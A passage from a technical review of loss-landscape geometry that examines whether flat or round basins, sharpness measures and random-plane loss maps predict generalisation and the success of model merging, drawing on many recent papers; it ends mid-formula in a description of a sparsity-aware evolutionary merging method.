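A bound is only an upper limit, so the model with the lower bound can still have the higher test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It appears in a well-known bound, but in practice it typically correlates with generalisation in the opposite direction to the one the bound suggests.

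### Roundness at a fixed trace

We can test whether these arguments also favour round basins by comparing two bowls in the weights x and y, the elongated ½(100x² + y²) and the round ½(50.5x² + 50.5y²). Both have a Hessian trace of 101.

A shift of 0.1 in a random direction raises the loss by 0.25 on average in both the round bowl and the stretched one. A shift of 0.1 in the worst direction raises it by 0.25 in the round bowl and 0.5 in the stretched one. The PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise in every direction depends on the trace of the Hessian, so roundness does not affect it.

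Adding more noise along flat directions and less along steep ones gives a tighter bound than adding equal noise in every direction. This bound depends mainly on the product of the eigenvalues, which is 100 for the stretched bowl and about 2,550 for the round one, so the stretched bowl gets the lower bound. It also has a bigger basin. The region where the loss rises by less than 1 has an area of 0.63, compared with 0.12 for the round bowl. Because of this larger basin, the stretched model's weights can be written with fewer digits while keeping its loss low. This matters because some authors defend flat minima by arguing that models with short descriptions overfit less.

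| Argument | What it depends on | Better basin at the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in a random direction | Trace | No difference |
| Shift in the worst direction | Largest eigenvalue | Round |
| PAC-Bayes with equal noise | Trace | No difference |
| PAC-Bayes with matched noise, volume, description length | Mainly the product of the eigenvalues | Stretched |

Only the worst-direction argument favours roundness. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, build on it to make the most direct case that evenness matters. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares pᵢ and compute the Rényi entropy of order a,

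log(Σ pᵢᵃ) / (1 − a),

which is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Their sharpness measure is the negative of this entropy. At order 2 the entropy is exactly the logarithm of the effective rank, so their claim is very close to the claim that round basins are better.

The argument for Rényi sharpness is that without an especially steep direction, a small change in the data can't raise the loss much. This holds only if the trace, the sum of the curvatures, is fixed, and Rényi sharpness ignores the trace. A bowl with every curvature equal to 1,000 has the same Rényi sharpness as one with every curvature equal to 0.001. The benefit of ignoring the trace is that rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network can't change that layer's Rényi sharpness.

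Zhang, Sun and Liu also prove two generalisation bounds that fall as the entropy rises. The first starts from an earlier bound by Jia and Su that grows with the product of the eigenvalues. At a fixed trace, that product is largest when the eigenvalues are equal, so Jia and Su's bound is highest for a round basin. The second compares the volume of an ellipsoid with that of a ball around it, and the ellipsoid's volume shrinks as the same product grows. The new bounds can be valid upper limits, but they don't show that a rounder basin generalises better at the same trace.

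The experiments are more favourable to Rényi sharpness. Across ResNets and small vision transformers trained with different settings, it correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) than the trace and several other measures did. For each comparison, the researchers plotted the order a that gave the highest correlation, which makes Rényi sharpness look better, although they also tuned two of the other measures. They say that the shape of the spectrum predicted the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

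They also trained networks with a penalty based on Rényi sharpness. These networks reached 63.3% accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 62.6% for the best rival method and 59.6% for ordinary training. But the gain can't be credited to evenness alone, because the penalty uses squared gradients in place of the Hessian and, for orders above 1, perturbs the weights along the gradient, as the standard sharpness-aware method SAM does.

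Even if Zhang, Sun and Liu are right, a random plane is a poor way to measure evenness, because its contours look round whenever the effective rank is above a few hundred. Also, their invariance result applies to one layer at a time, but a random plane perturbs all the layers at once.

### The ResNet comparison

The plots that made random planes popular seemed to show a strong link between basin shape and test error. Li and colleagues trained ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10, with and without skip connections, and plotted their loss along filter-normalised random directions. The deeper networks without skip connections had sharp minima with chaotic surroundings, and much higher test errors.

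| Layers | Skip connections | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| 20 | No | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| 56 | No | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
| 56 | No | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| 110 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| 110 | No | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, removing the skip connections from the 56-layer network raised its test error by 7.4 percentage points and its training error by 6.4. Most of the extra test error therefore came from fitting the training data poorly, rather than from fitting it well and generalising badly. Poor fitting isn't the whole explanation, because the network without skip connections fitted the training set well when trained at 0.01, yet its test error was still 4.9 points higher than that of the network with them.

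Li and colleagues also multiplied the number of filters per layer by 2, 4 and 8. The wider networks had flatter minima, and sharpness tracked test error closely. But with skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same width and shape for 20 layers as for 110, even though the test error was 7.37% with 20 layers and 5.79% with 110.

The comparison's only observation about roundness is that the contours near the minimum of the 56-layer network without skip connections were noticeably elongated. That network also had a sharper minimum and a higher training error, so the comparison can't isolate any effect of the elongation on generalisation.

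In 2024, Li, Li and Zhan re-examined the chaotic surfaces. Their own 110-layer network without skip connections had barely learned anything, with 10.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. This doesn't explain the original 110-layer picture, because the original network, trained by Li and colleagues, was about 84% accurate. The 56-layer networks are a fairer comparison, with accuracies of 87.0% in the re-examination and 86.7% in the original at the higher learning rate. Around the re-examined 56-layer network, the chaos was almost entirely at losses higher than random guessing would give, so we can infer little from it about how well the trained network at the centre generalises.

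Merged models also differ from these examples because they have the same architecture as their parents. Skip connections and extra filters could smooth the loss surface and lower the test error for separate reasons. If so, smoothing the surface another way would not improve the model.

### The reparameterisation argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. A ReLU network's weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs, so the rescaled copies have the same test error. At any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, such a rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In a deeper network, it can make many eigenvalues large at once, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues that may stay small is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

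Volume has the same problem if the basin includes every connected point with low loss. In the earlier network with output a·ReLU(wx) and a target of 1 at x = 1, the settings with aw within 0.1 of 1 form a strip along a curve. The strip gets thinner as w grows, but only in proportion to 1/w, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the basin around every minimum has infinite volume provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

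For ordinary ReLU networks, their construction did not defeat one measure, the largest rise in loss within a random subspace, which is related to what a random plane shows. This measure does fail for networks with weight normalisation, which stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately. In those networks, any minimum has an equivalent copy that looks arbitrarily flat, even in a random subspace.

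The argument shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well. Sharpness could still correlate with poor generalisation among the networks that training normally produces, since training may never reach the rescaled copies. Dinh and colleagues accept that researchers had observed such a correlation, and ask for definitions of flatness that account for the parameterisation.

Adaptive sharpness is one reply. It is the average or the largest rise in loss under noise scaled to the size of each weight. If the noise on weight wᵢ has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, the average rise for small ρ is

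½ρ² Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

Rescaling a layer leaves this sum unchanged. The average curvature of a filter-normalised map has almost the same formula, with the filter's mean squared weight in place of wᵢ². Testing adaptive sharpness is therefore close to testing the width of such maps.

Other researchers try to remove the symmetries completely. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* treats all rescaled or reordered copies of a network as a single point, defines flatness on the resulting space, and proves theorems linking this flatness to generalisation. The approach is harder to apply to transformers because they have more symmetries. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) handles transformers only by assuming that their symmetries behave regularly in the region it studies.

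### A large test of normalised sharpness

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error among models with the same architecture and training set. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.3 means the flatter model has the lower test error in 65% of pairs.

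The correlation was close to zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. It was at most 0.04 for 50 BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds. These results use the largest rise in loss, but the average rise, which is closer to what a map shows, didn't predict generalisation consistently either.

They then looked at 72 CLIP models from Wortsman and colleagues' model-soup experiments, so the result is especially relevant to merging. Sharpness did not indicate which models had the lowest error on ImageNet. On three related datasets of drawings, unusual renderings or difficult photographs, the flatter models did consistently worse.

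The likely explanation is the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter minima, and they can also improve generalisation when a network trains from scratch. In fine-tuning, however, a high learning rate can damage features that the base model learned from a much larger dataset, so flatter minima can be associated with worse results on unfamiliar data.

In a smaller experiment, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only models with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter models tended to have lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure corrected for the scale of the network's outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68 without the correction, which means the sharper model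 had the lower test error in 84% of pairs.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) extended the CLIP test to models on the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Sharpness measured over the whole network again did not reflect how well these models did on shifted data. Sharpness measured layer by layer did better, but a standard random plane can't show the sharpness of individual layers.

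A simple model helps explain why no single sharpness measure works for every problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear predictor in which the coefficient of each input is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the noise is suitably scaled, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A small sum suits problems in which only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum suits problems in which many inputs matter about equally.

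In the same model, a rounder basin can go with worse generalisation. The rescaled Hessian has one nonzero curvature per input, proportional to |βᵢ|. A predictor with evenly spread coefficients therefore has equal curvatures and a rounder basin, while one that relies on a few inputs has an elongated basin. If only a few inputs affect the right answer, the accurate predictor has the elongated basin.

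### Transformers and language models

Recent results for language models give little support to the idea that a wide basin means good generalisation. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. Classical sharpness did not reliably predict generalisation. With AdamW, an optimiser widely used for language models, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss, and the correlation was strong. Measures based on training dynamics were better predictors.

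In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve while its basin narrows. They trained language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. They scaled the noise to the spread of the initial weights, so models of the same size received the same amount of noise however long they had trained.

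Their main results are for a model with 30 million weights. Longer training lowered its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, but also made a given amount of noise raise perplexity more. A given rise in loss raises perplexity less when perplexity is already low, so the loss itself must have become more sensitive to noise too. With noise added, perplexity first fell and then rose as training got longer, and it started rising earlier when the noise was larger.

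The same pattern appeared when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the models. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They didn't see this drop in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

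Chen and colleagues found that basins widened with model size, whereas Springer and colleagues changed the length of training at a fixed size, so their results need not conflict. Chen and colleagues also describe pre-training as the stage that creates the basin. This is compatible with later narrowing, since an untrained network has no abilities to lose and a basin could form early and then shrink.

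The choice of score could also matter. Longer training may make a model more confident in its right answers, which would widen the flat floor on a map of benchmark scores even if the loss became more sensitive. The scale of the weights could matter too, because Springer and colleagues add noise of a fixed absolute size. If the weights shrank or grew during training, a filter-normalised map could show a different trend. Plotting both loss and benchmark scores for checkpoints from a single training run, with and without normalisation, would help separate these effects.

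A narrower basin is not a sign that one merged model performs worse than another at the centre. In the 30-million-weight experiment, the model with the narrowest basin had the lowest perplexity as long as no noise was added.

### A map describes one dataset

The loss on each dataset is a separate function of the same weights, so a map drawn with one dataset doesn't determine the map for another, even at the centre.

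Suppose a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, using two clues. The clue s is 1 if the grammar supports the conclusion and −1 otherwise. The clue o is 1 if the two sentences share the same words and −1 otherwise. The model outputs w₁s + w₂o, and the correct output is always s.

In dataset A the clues always agree, so the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². In dataset B they always disagree, so it is ½(w₁ − w₂ − 1)². The model (1, 0) relies on grammar and the model (0, 1) relies on shared words. Both have zero loss on A, and their maps on A along the same directions are identical at every point, so no measurement of width, roundness or symmetry on A can distinguish them. On B, however, the first model's loss is 0 and the second's is 2.

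Something similar happens in real language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The models came from 100 runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but it ranged from 5% to 55% on part of HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words.

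Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness on MNLI predicted accuracy on HANS poorly. They also measured the loss along straight lines between models. There was little or no barrier between models that relied on shared words, or between models that handled the HANS pairs well, but there was often a large barrier between the two groups. Grouping the models by these barriers predicted their HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did. A similar grouping worked for models trained to recognise paraphrases.

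The groups also differed somewhat in their accuracy on MNLI itself, so part of the difference on HANS could reflect how well each model had learned the original task. Still, the useful information came from MNLI loss along the lines between models, and a random plane through a single model almost never contains such a line.

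## Does basin shape predict how well models merge?

The plain average of two parent models A and B is the midpoint of their parameters, m = (θ_A + θ_B)/2, and the displacement from A to B is Δ = θ_B − θ_A. In a quadratic model of the loss, the curvature along Δ determines how the midpoint compares with its parents. High curvature helps the midpoint if the parents share one loss and hurts it if each parent has its own task.

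### Parents that share one loss

Let g and H be the gradient and the Hessian at the midpoint. The parents are half a displacement away on either side, so

L(θ_A) = L(m) − ½gᵀΔ + ⅛ΔᵀHΔ

L(θ_B) = L(m) + ½gᵀΔ + ⅛ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient terms cancel in the average, which leaves

L(m) = ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] − ⅛ΔᵀHΔ.

The merged model's loss is therefore ΔᵀHΔ/8 below the average loss of its parents. In the bowl ½(100x² + y²), the parents (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1) have ΔᵀHΔ = 8, so merging lowers the loss by 1. Parents at (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have ΔᵀHΔ = 4, so merging lowers the loss by only 0.5. If the bowl were flat along Δ, merging would not lower the loss at all.

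The gain is the parents' average loss minus the merged model's loss. If one parent has a loss of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the merged model has a lower loss than the better parent only if the gain exceeds 0.2.

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) bounds the merged model's loss for any number of parents. This loss is at most the parents' average loss minus a quadratic gain, plus a remainder for third-order terms and a penalty for differences between the parents' tasks.

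Real losses aren't quadratic, but the formula still holds if we replace H with a weighted average of the Hessian along the line between the parents. The weights come from the three-point second difference and are highest at the midpoint.

The curvature at the parents can therefore be misleading. For the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² and the parents (1, 1) and (−1, −1), ΔᵀHΔ is 32 at each parent but −16 at the midpoint. Its weighted average is −8, so the midpoint's loss is 1 above the parents' average, which is the barrier found earlier. A close-up map of either parent would show only a valley, even if it were drawn along Δ.

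### Parents with different tasks

Now suppose that A is at the minimum of the loss L₁ for one task and B is at the minimum of L₂ for another. The midpoint is half a displacement from each minimum, so

L₁(m) = L₁(θ_A) + ⅛ΔᵀH₁Δ

L₂(m) = L₂(θ_B) + ⅛ΔᵀH₂Δ.

Curvature along Δ now measures how much merging raises the loss. The two results are consistent because they use different baselines. Suppose both tasks have the same Hessian, ΔᵀHΔ is 8, and both minimum losses are zero. Each specialist has a loss of 0 on its own task and 4 on the other, for a total of 4. The merge has a loss of 1 on each task, so its total of 2 is lower than either specialist's, even though it does worse on each task than the specialist for that task.

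If the curvatures differ, the midpoint doesn't minimize the total loss. With curvature 9 along Δ for the first task, curvature 1 for the second and a displacement of length 1, the total loss is 1.25 at the midpoint and 0.45 a tenth of the way from A to B.

In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a method called EpiMer. It estimates each task's curvature in a small subspace built from the parents' displacements, and weights the parents accordingly. The closest comparison is TSV-M, which uses the same subspace but ignores curvature. On eight image-classification tasks, EpiMer's average accuracy was 83.3% and TSV-M's was 82.2% with the smallest of three CLIP models. The averages were 87.0% and 86.5% with the next model, and 90.65% and 90.59% with the largest. Lu and colleagues chose each method's scaling factor from the same accuracy sweep they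 report, so the smallest difference means little.

Fisher averaging uses curvature more crudely, assigning one curvature estimate to each weight and ignoring interactions between weights. On the smallest model, it reached 53.9%, below the plain average's 65.3%.

### A thousandfold difference on the same map

A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999,999 eigenvalues of 0.1 has a trace of about 100,100 and an effective rank of about 501,000. In a random plane with perpendicular axes of equal length, the two curvatures differ by about 0.2% on average, so the contours look like circles.

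Two pairs of parents on this surface each have a displacement of length 1. The first pair differs along the steep direction, which makes ΔᵀHΔ/8 equal to 12.5, and the second differs along a shallow one, which makes it 0.0125. Merging the first pair therefore changes the loss a thousand times as much, yet maps along random directions look the same for all four parents and both merged models.

If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is an upper limit on the curvature along any direction of length 1. Here that limit is 100,100, a thousand times the largest curvature that occurs. The largest eigenvalue gives a much tighter limit. The damage to a task is at most its largest eigenvalue times ‖Δ‖²/8.

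*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a sharply curved layer that fine-tuning barely changed matters less to a merge than a moderately curved layer with a large displacement. Its index for ranking layers takes displacement into account but assumes equal curvature in every direction. In the example above, the same assumption would give 0.0125 for both pairs.

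Real displacements can be very different from typical random ones. In Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, fine-tuning raised the loss about 20 times as much as random noise did, even though its displacement was a hundredth as long. If both rises were quadratic, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction would be more than 100,000 times the curvature along the random one.

### Barriers and the order of neurons

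Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss on the straight line between them stays about as low as at its ends. This is not enough to make merging worthwhile when the models share a task, because the merged model must also have a lower loss than its parents.

Two models are more likely to be connected by a low-loss path if they share the start of their training. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, split training runs in two at different points and plotted the loss along the line between the finished branches. The loss rose between branches that split early but dipped between those that split late enough, so that the merged model had a lower loss than either branch.

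Networks trained from different random starts are also harder to merge because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x with two hidden neurons, whose input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions sets both input weights to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every x.

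Basin shape does not by itself determine how well two models merge. If a network is copied and the copy's hidden neurons are reordered, the two Hessians have the same eigenvalues, so the basins have the same width, roundness and volume. The two loss maps are also identical if the random directions are reordered in the same way. Yet merging the network with the reordered copy can severely damage its performance, whereas merging it with an exact duplicate changes nothing.

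Permutation alignment reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues aligned two separately trained ResNet-18 image classifiers by choosing the neuron order that made their weights most similar. Networks trained with larger learning rates were easier to align. Larger learning rates also tended to lower the loss barriers between small GPT-2 models trained from scratch, but even with alignment, the averaged model was never better than the models it came from. Copies fine-tuned from one base model usually keep its neuron order, so they can often be averaged without alignment.

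### Slices that contain the models

A shared random plane is nearly perpendicular to Δ, so a slice meant to describe a merge has to use directions computed from the models' weights.

The simplest is the line between the parents. For each task, compute the loss at (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B for about 25 values of t from −0.25 to 1.25, so that the plot also shows a little of what lies beyond the parents. The loss barrier is the largest value of

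L(t) − [(1 − t)L(0) + tL(1)]

for t between 0 and 1. A line hides everything beside it. A barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss, and a task-arithmetic merge of two models isn't on the line at all unless λ is ½.

Three models define a plane. Izmailov and colleagues used such planes in 2018 to study the averaging of weights from a single training run. For models A, B and C, the axes are

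u = θ_B − θ_A

v = (θ_C − θ_A) − [uᵀ(θ_C − θ_A) / uᵀu] · u,

each divided by its own length. The subtraction makes the axes perpendicular, and dividing by length gives both the same scale.

If A is the base model and B and C are fine-tuned from it, the plane contains B, C, their average and every task-arithmetic merge of the two. Merges that use a different mixture in each layer or include a fourth model are usually outside the plane.

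*Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Jung and Baik, 2025) plots merges of eight models by varying two of the coefficients and holding the other six fixed. The axes are the coefficients, so one unit along an axis moves the weights by the full length of the corresponding displacement. This is convenient for choosing coefficients but less suitable for judging roundness, because displacements of unequal length stretch the contours.

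For more than three models, a principal-component plane is a common choice. Lu and colleagues stack the weights of all the fine-tuned models, centre the plane on their mean, and use the two directions along which the models vary most. With three models, this gives the same plane as before. With more, the parents are generally off the plane, and each marker shows only where a parent projects onto it, so the loss plotted there is not that parent's loss.

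How much such a plane leaves out depends on the displacements. If eight models have displacements of equal length at right angles to one another, the differences between the models spread evenly over seven dimensions. Any two components then cover only 2/7 (29%) of the variance, and the choice of those two is arbitrary.

Lu and colleagues' maps show a low-loss basin around each fine-tuned CLIP model and high barriers between the minima for different tasks. They consider this consistent with their assumption that, for each task, all the fine-tuned models lie in one basin of nearly constant loss. High barriers between the models would contradict that assumption. But the models can lie some distance from the plane the map shows, so a barrier on the map may not exist on the straight line between them. Plotting the loss along that line would show whether it does.

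### Learning rates, flatness and merging gains

Zhang, Theus and colleagues tested how training settings affect merging. In their main experiments, they trained a network at a constant learning rate, saved checkpoints, and continued each checkpoint as two separate runs with a decaying learning rate. They then averaged the two finished models. Both models were trained on the same task and shared a long period of training before they split.

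Merging ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, raised median test accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the learning rate was 0.2 and by 0.2 points when the learning rate was 0.01. The individual models were about equally accurate, at around 75%, so their accuracy alone would not have predicted which pairs gained more.

Smaller batches and higher momentum had similar effects. When Zhang, Theus and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size together, the results tracked a single quantity, the learning rate divided by B(1 − μ), where B is the batch size and μ the momentum. This quantity measures how much random noise training adds to the weights. The gain rose with this noise up to a point and then fell, and merging failed at very high learning rates.

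The better-merging models were not in flatter minima as usually measured by the top Hessian eigenvalue. In an appendix, Zhang, Theus and colleagues report that a larger learning rate led to larger top eigenvalues. The appendix also includes loss maps of planes through the base and both fine-tuned models. Low and high noise both produced broad, flat corridors between the fine-tuned models, while at intermediate noise, where merging helped most, the loss dipped between them.

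The shared-loss formula predicts this pattern, since merging gives no gain in a corridor that is flat along Δ. It doesn't explain why noise helps, because noise could increase ΔᵀHΔ by moving the branches further apart, by separating them along steeper directions, or both.

The formula is also a reason to map the test loss rather than the training loss. The parents' training loss was already close to zero, the lowest it can go, so merging could barely reduce it. The gain had to come from the test loss along Δ, whose curvature may differ from that of the training loss.

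Fine-tuned models gave a similar result. Zhang, Theus and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on satellite images with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The lowest rate gave a quarter of the gain that the highest rate did, although they describe its solutions as lying in a flatter region. They don't give a curvature measurement to support this, so the comparison is weak evidence about flatness.

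Merging produced the largest gain at the highest learning rate, but the parents there were the least accurate, and merging only partly made up for this. The most accurate merged models came from a moderate rate of 0.00003. Merged accuracy is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than gain, since a large gain can reflect poor parents.

Several of their experiments vary the task-arithmetic coefficient to follow the line from the base model through the merged model. This line usually contains neither parent model. The table shows these slices alongside the plane for aligned networks.

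| Models | Slice | Learning rate that looks flatter | Learning rate that merges better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained ResNet-18s, aligned | Plane through three points | Larger | Larger |
| ImageNet model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Base through merge | Larger | Larger |
| Two branches of one CIFAR-10 run | Base through merge | Smaller | Larger |
| CLIP models fine-tuned on two different tasks | Base through merge | Larger, up to 0.00003 | Larger, up to 0.00003 |

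Flatter models merged better in the second row but not in the third, although both rows merge models for the same dataset. The main difference is the base model, which was trained on other data in the second row and taken from an earlier stage of the same training run in the third.

The last row is the best evidence here that flatness helps merging, because it concerns different tasks, where the quadratic model predicts that curvature does harm. In the same experiment, task arithmetic was more sensitive to the coefficient than TIES, which removes small changes and resolves sign conflicts. At the best learning rate, TIES kept 88.0% of the parents' accuracy and task arithmetic kept 85.9%.

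Even there, the learning rate changes flatness, the size of the displacement and the quality of the parents at once, so the slices can't show which of these improved the merge. Since every slice in the table runs through the base, the merge or the parents, none tests whether a random plane would have predicted the result.

### Flattening the parents before merging

Training methods that deliberately flatten the basin provide a more direct test. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. In practice, it takes a short step in the direction where the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The adaptive version, ASAM, scales the step to the size of each weight.

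Lee and colleagues apply ASAM while fine-tuning each parent. Merging shifts each parent's weights away from their minimum, and a flatter basin should make the shift less harmful. The other parents' displacements are unknown during training, so ASAM's perturbation serves as a substitute, although the worst direction for one parent need not be the direction in which merging moves it. There is some justification for this substitute because the largest eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature, limits the damage that any displacement of a given length can do, and lowering that curvature lowers the limit.

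They merged CLIP models for eight image-classification tasks. With task arithmetic, ASAM raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.5% for the smaller model and from 73.4% to 76.8% for the larger. With plain averaging, the larger model improved only from 71.6% to 71.8%. Some of the improvement came from more accurate parent models, but with task arithmetic, the larger merged model also retained a larger share of its parents' accuracy, 82.5% compared with 79.3% without ASAM.

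In *SMAT*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on language models as well as CLIP, using five merging methods. They compared their own method, SMAT, with ordinary fine-tuning, ASAM and MergOPT, which adds random noise to the weights during training. SMAT simulates a merge by randomly shrinking the parent's displacement, dropping parts of it and adding noise to stand in for the other parents. The table gives the merged models' scores, averaged over the tasks and merging methods.

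| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ASAM | MergOPT | SMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 42.0 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 56.0 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 87.8 |

ASAM improved merged models on average for every base model. For the larger Llama model, the merged score rose even though the parents' average score fell from 62.9 to 62.1, so better parents can't explain the gain. The one clear exception was the smaller Llama model with plain averaging, where ASAM lowered the merged score from 39.9 to 38.1 although the parents had improved.

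MergOPT's results are the best evidence that the kind of flatness a random plane measures matters for merging. Near a minimum, the expected rise in loss under noise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so training under noise favours minima with a small trace. Training this way worked about as well as using ASAM's worst-case perturbation. In SMAT, removing the noise lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 2.1 points, more than removing either of the other two operations.

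These experiments suggest that flattening a parent makes it merge better, other things being equal, but the flatter of two existing parents won't necessarily merge better, because they can also differ in task, displacement and accuracy. The training methods may also affect things other than curvature. For example, if noise shortens the displacements, merging damages each task less even when the loss surface is unchanged.

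Gu and colleagues also drew a slice that suits this question. For task i, it plots the loss at

θ₀ + aΔᵢ + bu,

where Δᵢ is the parent's displacement from the base and u is 0.3 times the sum of the displacements for the other tasks. The parent is at a = 1, b = 0, and its task-arithmetic merge is at a = 0.3, b = 1. They used the same u for every training method, taken from ordinarily fine-tuned partners. SMAT had the broadest low-loss regions on all six tasks they plotted. Along a, however, one unit is the length of that method's own displacement, so a shorter displacement would also make the region look broader.

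Flatness can also be a goal of the merging step. Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, choose the merging coefficients with SAM, using a few unlabelled examples from each task. They derive a PAC-Bayes bound with one term for flatness and another for how much worse each parent does on the other parents' tasks. In this theory, flat parents can still merge badly if their tasks conflict. The basic bound applies to choosing one noisy parent at random rather than averaging the parents' weights. Extending it to the merged model requires treating the network as linear around the base.

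### Other predictors of merging success

A map of one model's loss landscape could predict how well that model merges only if mergeability is mostly a property of the model itself. Two recent studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether it is.

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) score each LoRA update by merging it repeatedly with random partners and testing how much of its training survives. In one experiment, each update taught a language model a single fact. Updates with a perfect score had nearly the same accuracy however well or badly their partners merged, which suggests that mergeability is a property of the update.

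An update was more likely to survive merging if the base model had come close to giving the right answer before fine-tuning, and this was the best predictor of survival. The size of the update was barely related to survival (rank correlation 0.10). In a second experiment with updates for whole tasks, however, the group that merged worst had unusually large updates.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, conclude that how well a model merges depends on its partner and the merging method. They merged all 190 pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on 20 image-classification tasks, using five methods, and tried to predict the results from 28 measurements of each pair. For pairs involving a task left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the actual results at an average of 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.65 for another. The two studies use different kinds of updates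 and define success differently, so both conclusions could hold in their own settings.

None of the 28 measurements is of curvature or basin width. Those with "effective rank" in their names describe the parents' displacements rather than the Hessian, and leaving them out slightly improved the predictions. The most useful measurement was the distance between the two models' loss gradients, with larger distances predicting worse merges.

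The quadratic model offers a possible reason. If both gradients come from the same quadratic loss, their difference is HΔ, the Hessian applied to the displacement. The length of this difference, the gradient distance, grows with the displacement and with the curvature in the directions where the parents differ. The inner product of the difference with Δ is ΔᵀHΔ. For different tasks, the gradient distance also reflects conflicts between the losses, so it doesn't measure curvature alone. But it depends on both parents, and computing it takes one gradient per model instead of a map with thousands of points.

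## A published comparison examined, and how to strengthen it

Zhang and colleagues posted *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* in February 2026. The paper draws loss maps for two merging methods along shared random directions and uses the basin shapes to explain why one method scores higher.

The two parents are versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, one fine-tuned for mathematics and one for multilingual tasks. Both come from a public set of 40 specialist models that *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced for testing merging methods. The mathematics parent trained on 591,000 examples and the multilingual parent on 5,940.

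### How the two methods search

Sparsity-aware evolution, or SAE, keeps a population of models that starts with the parents and pruned copies of them. At each step it pairs the models at random and merges each pair into one offspring, which replaces an existing model if it scores higher. The mixing coefficient for layer l is

λₗ = (s_A + ω_A) / (s_A + ω_A + s_B + ω_B),

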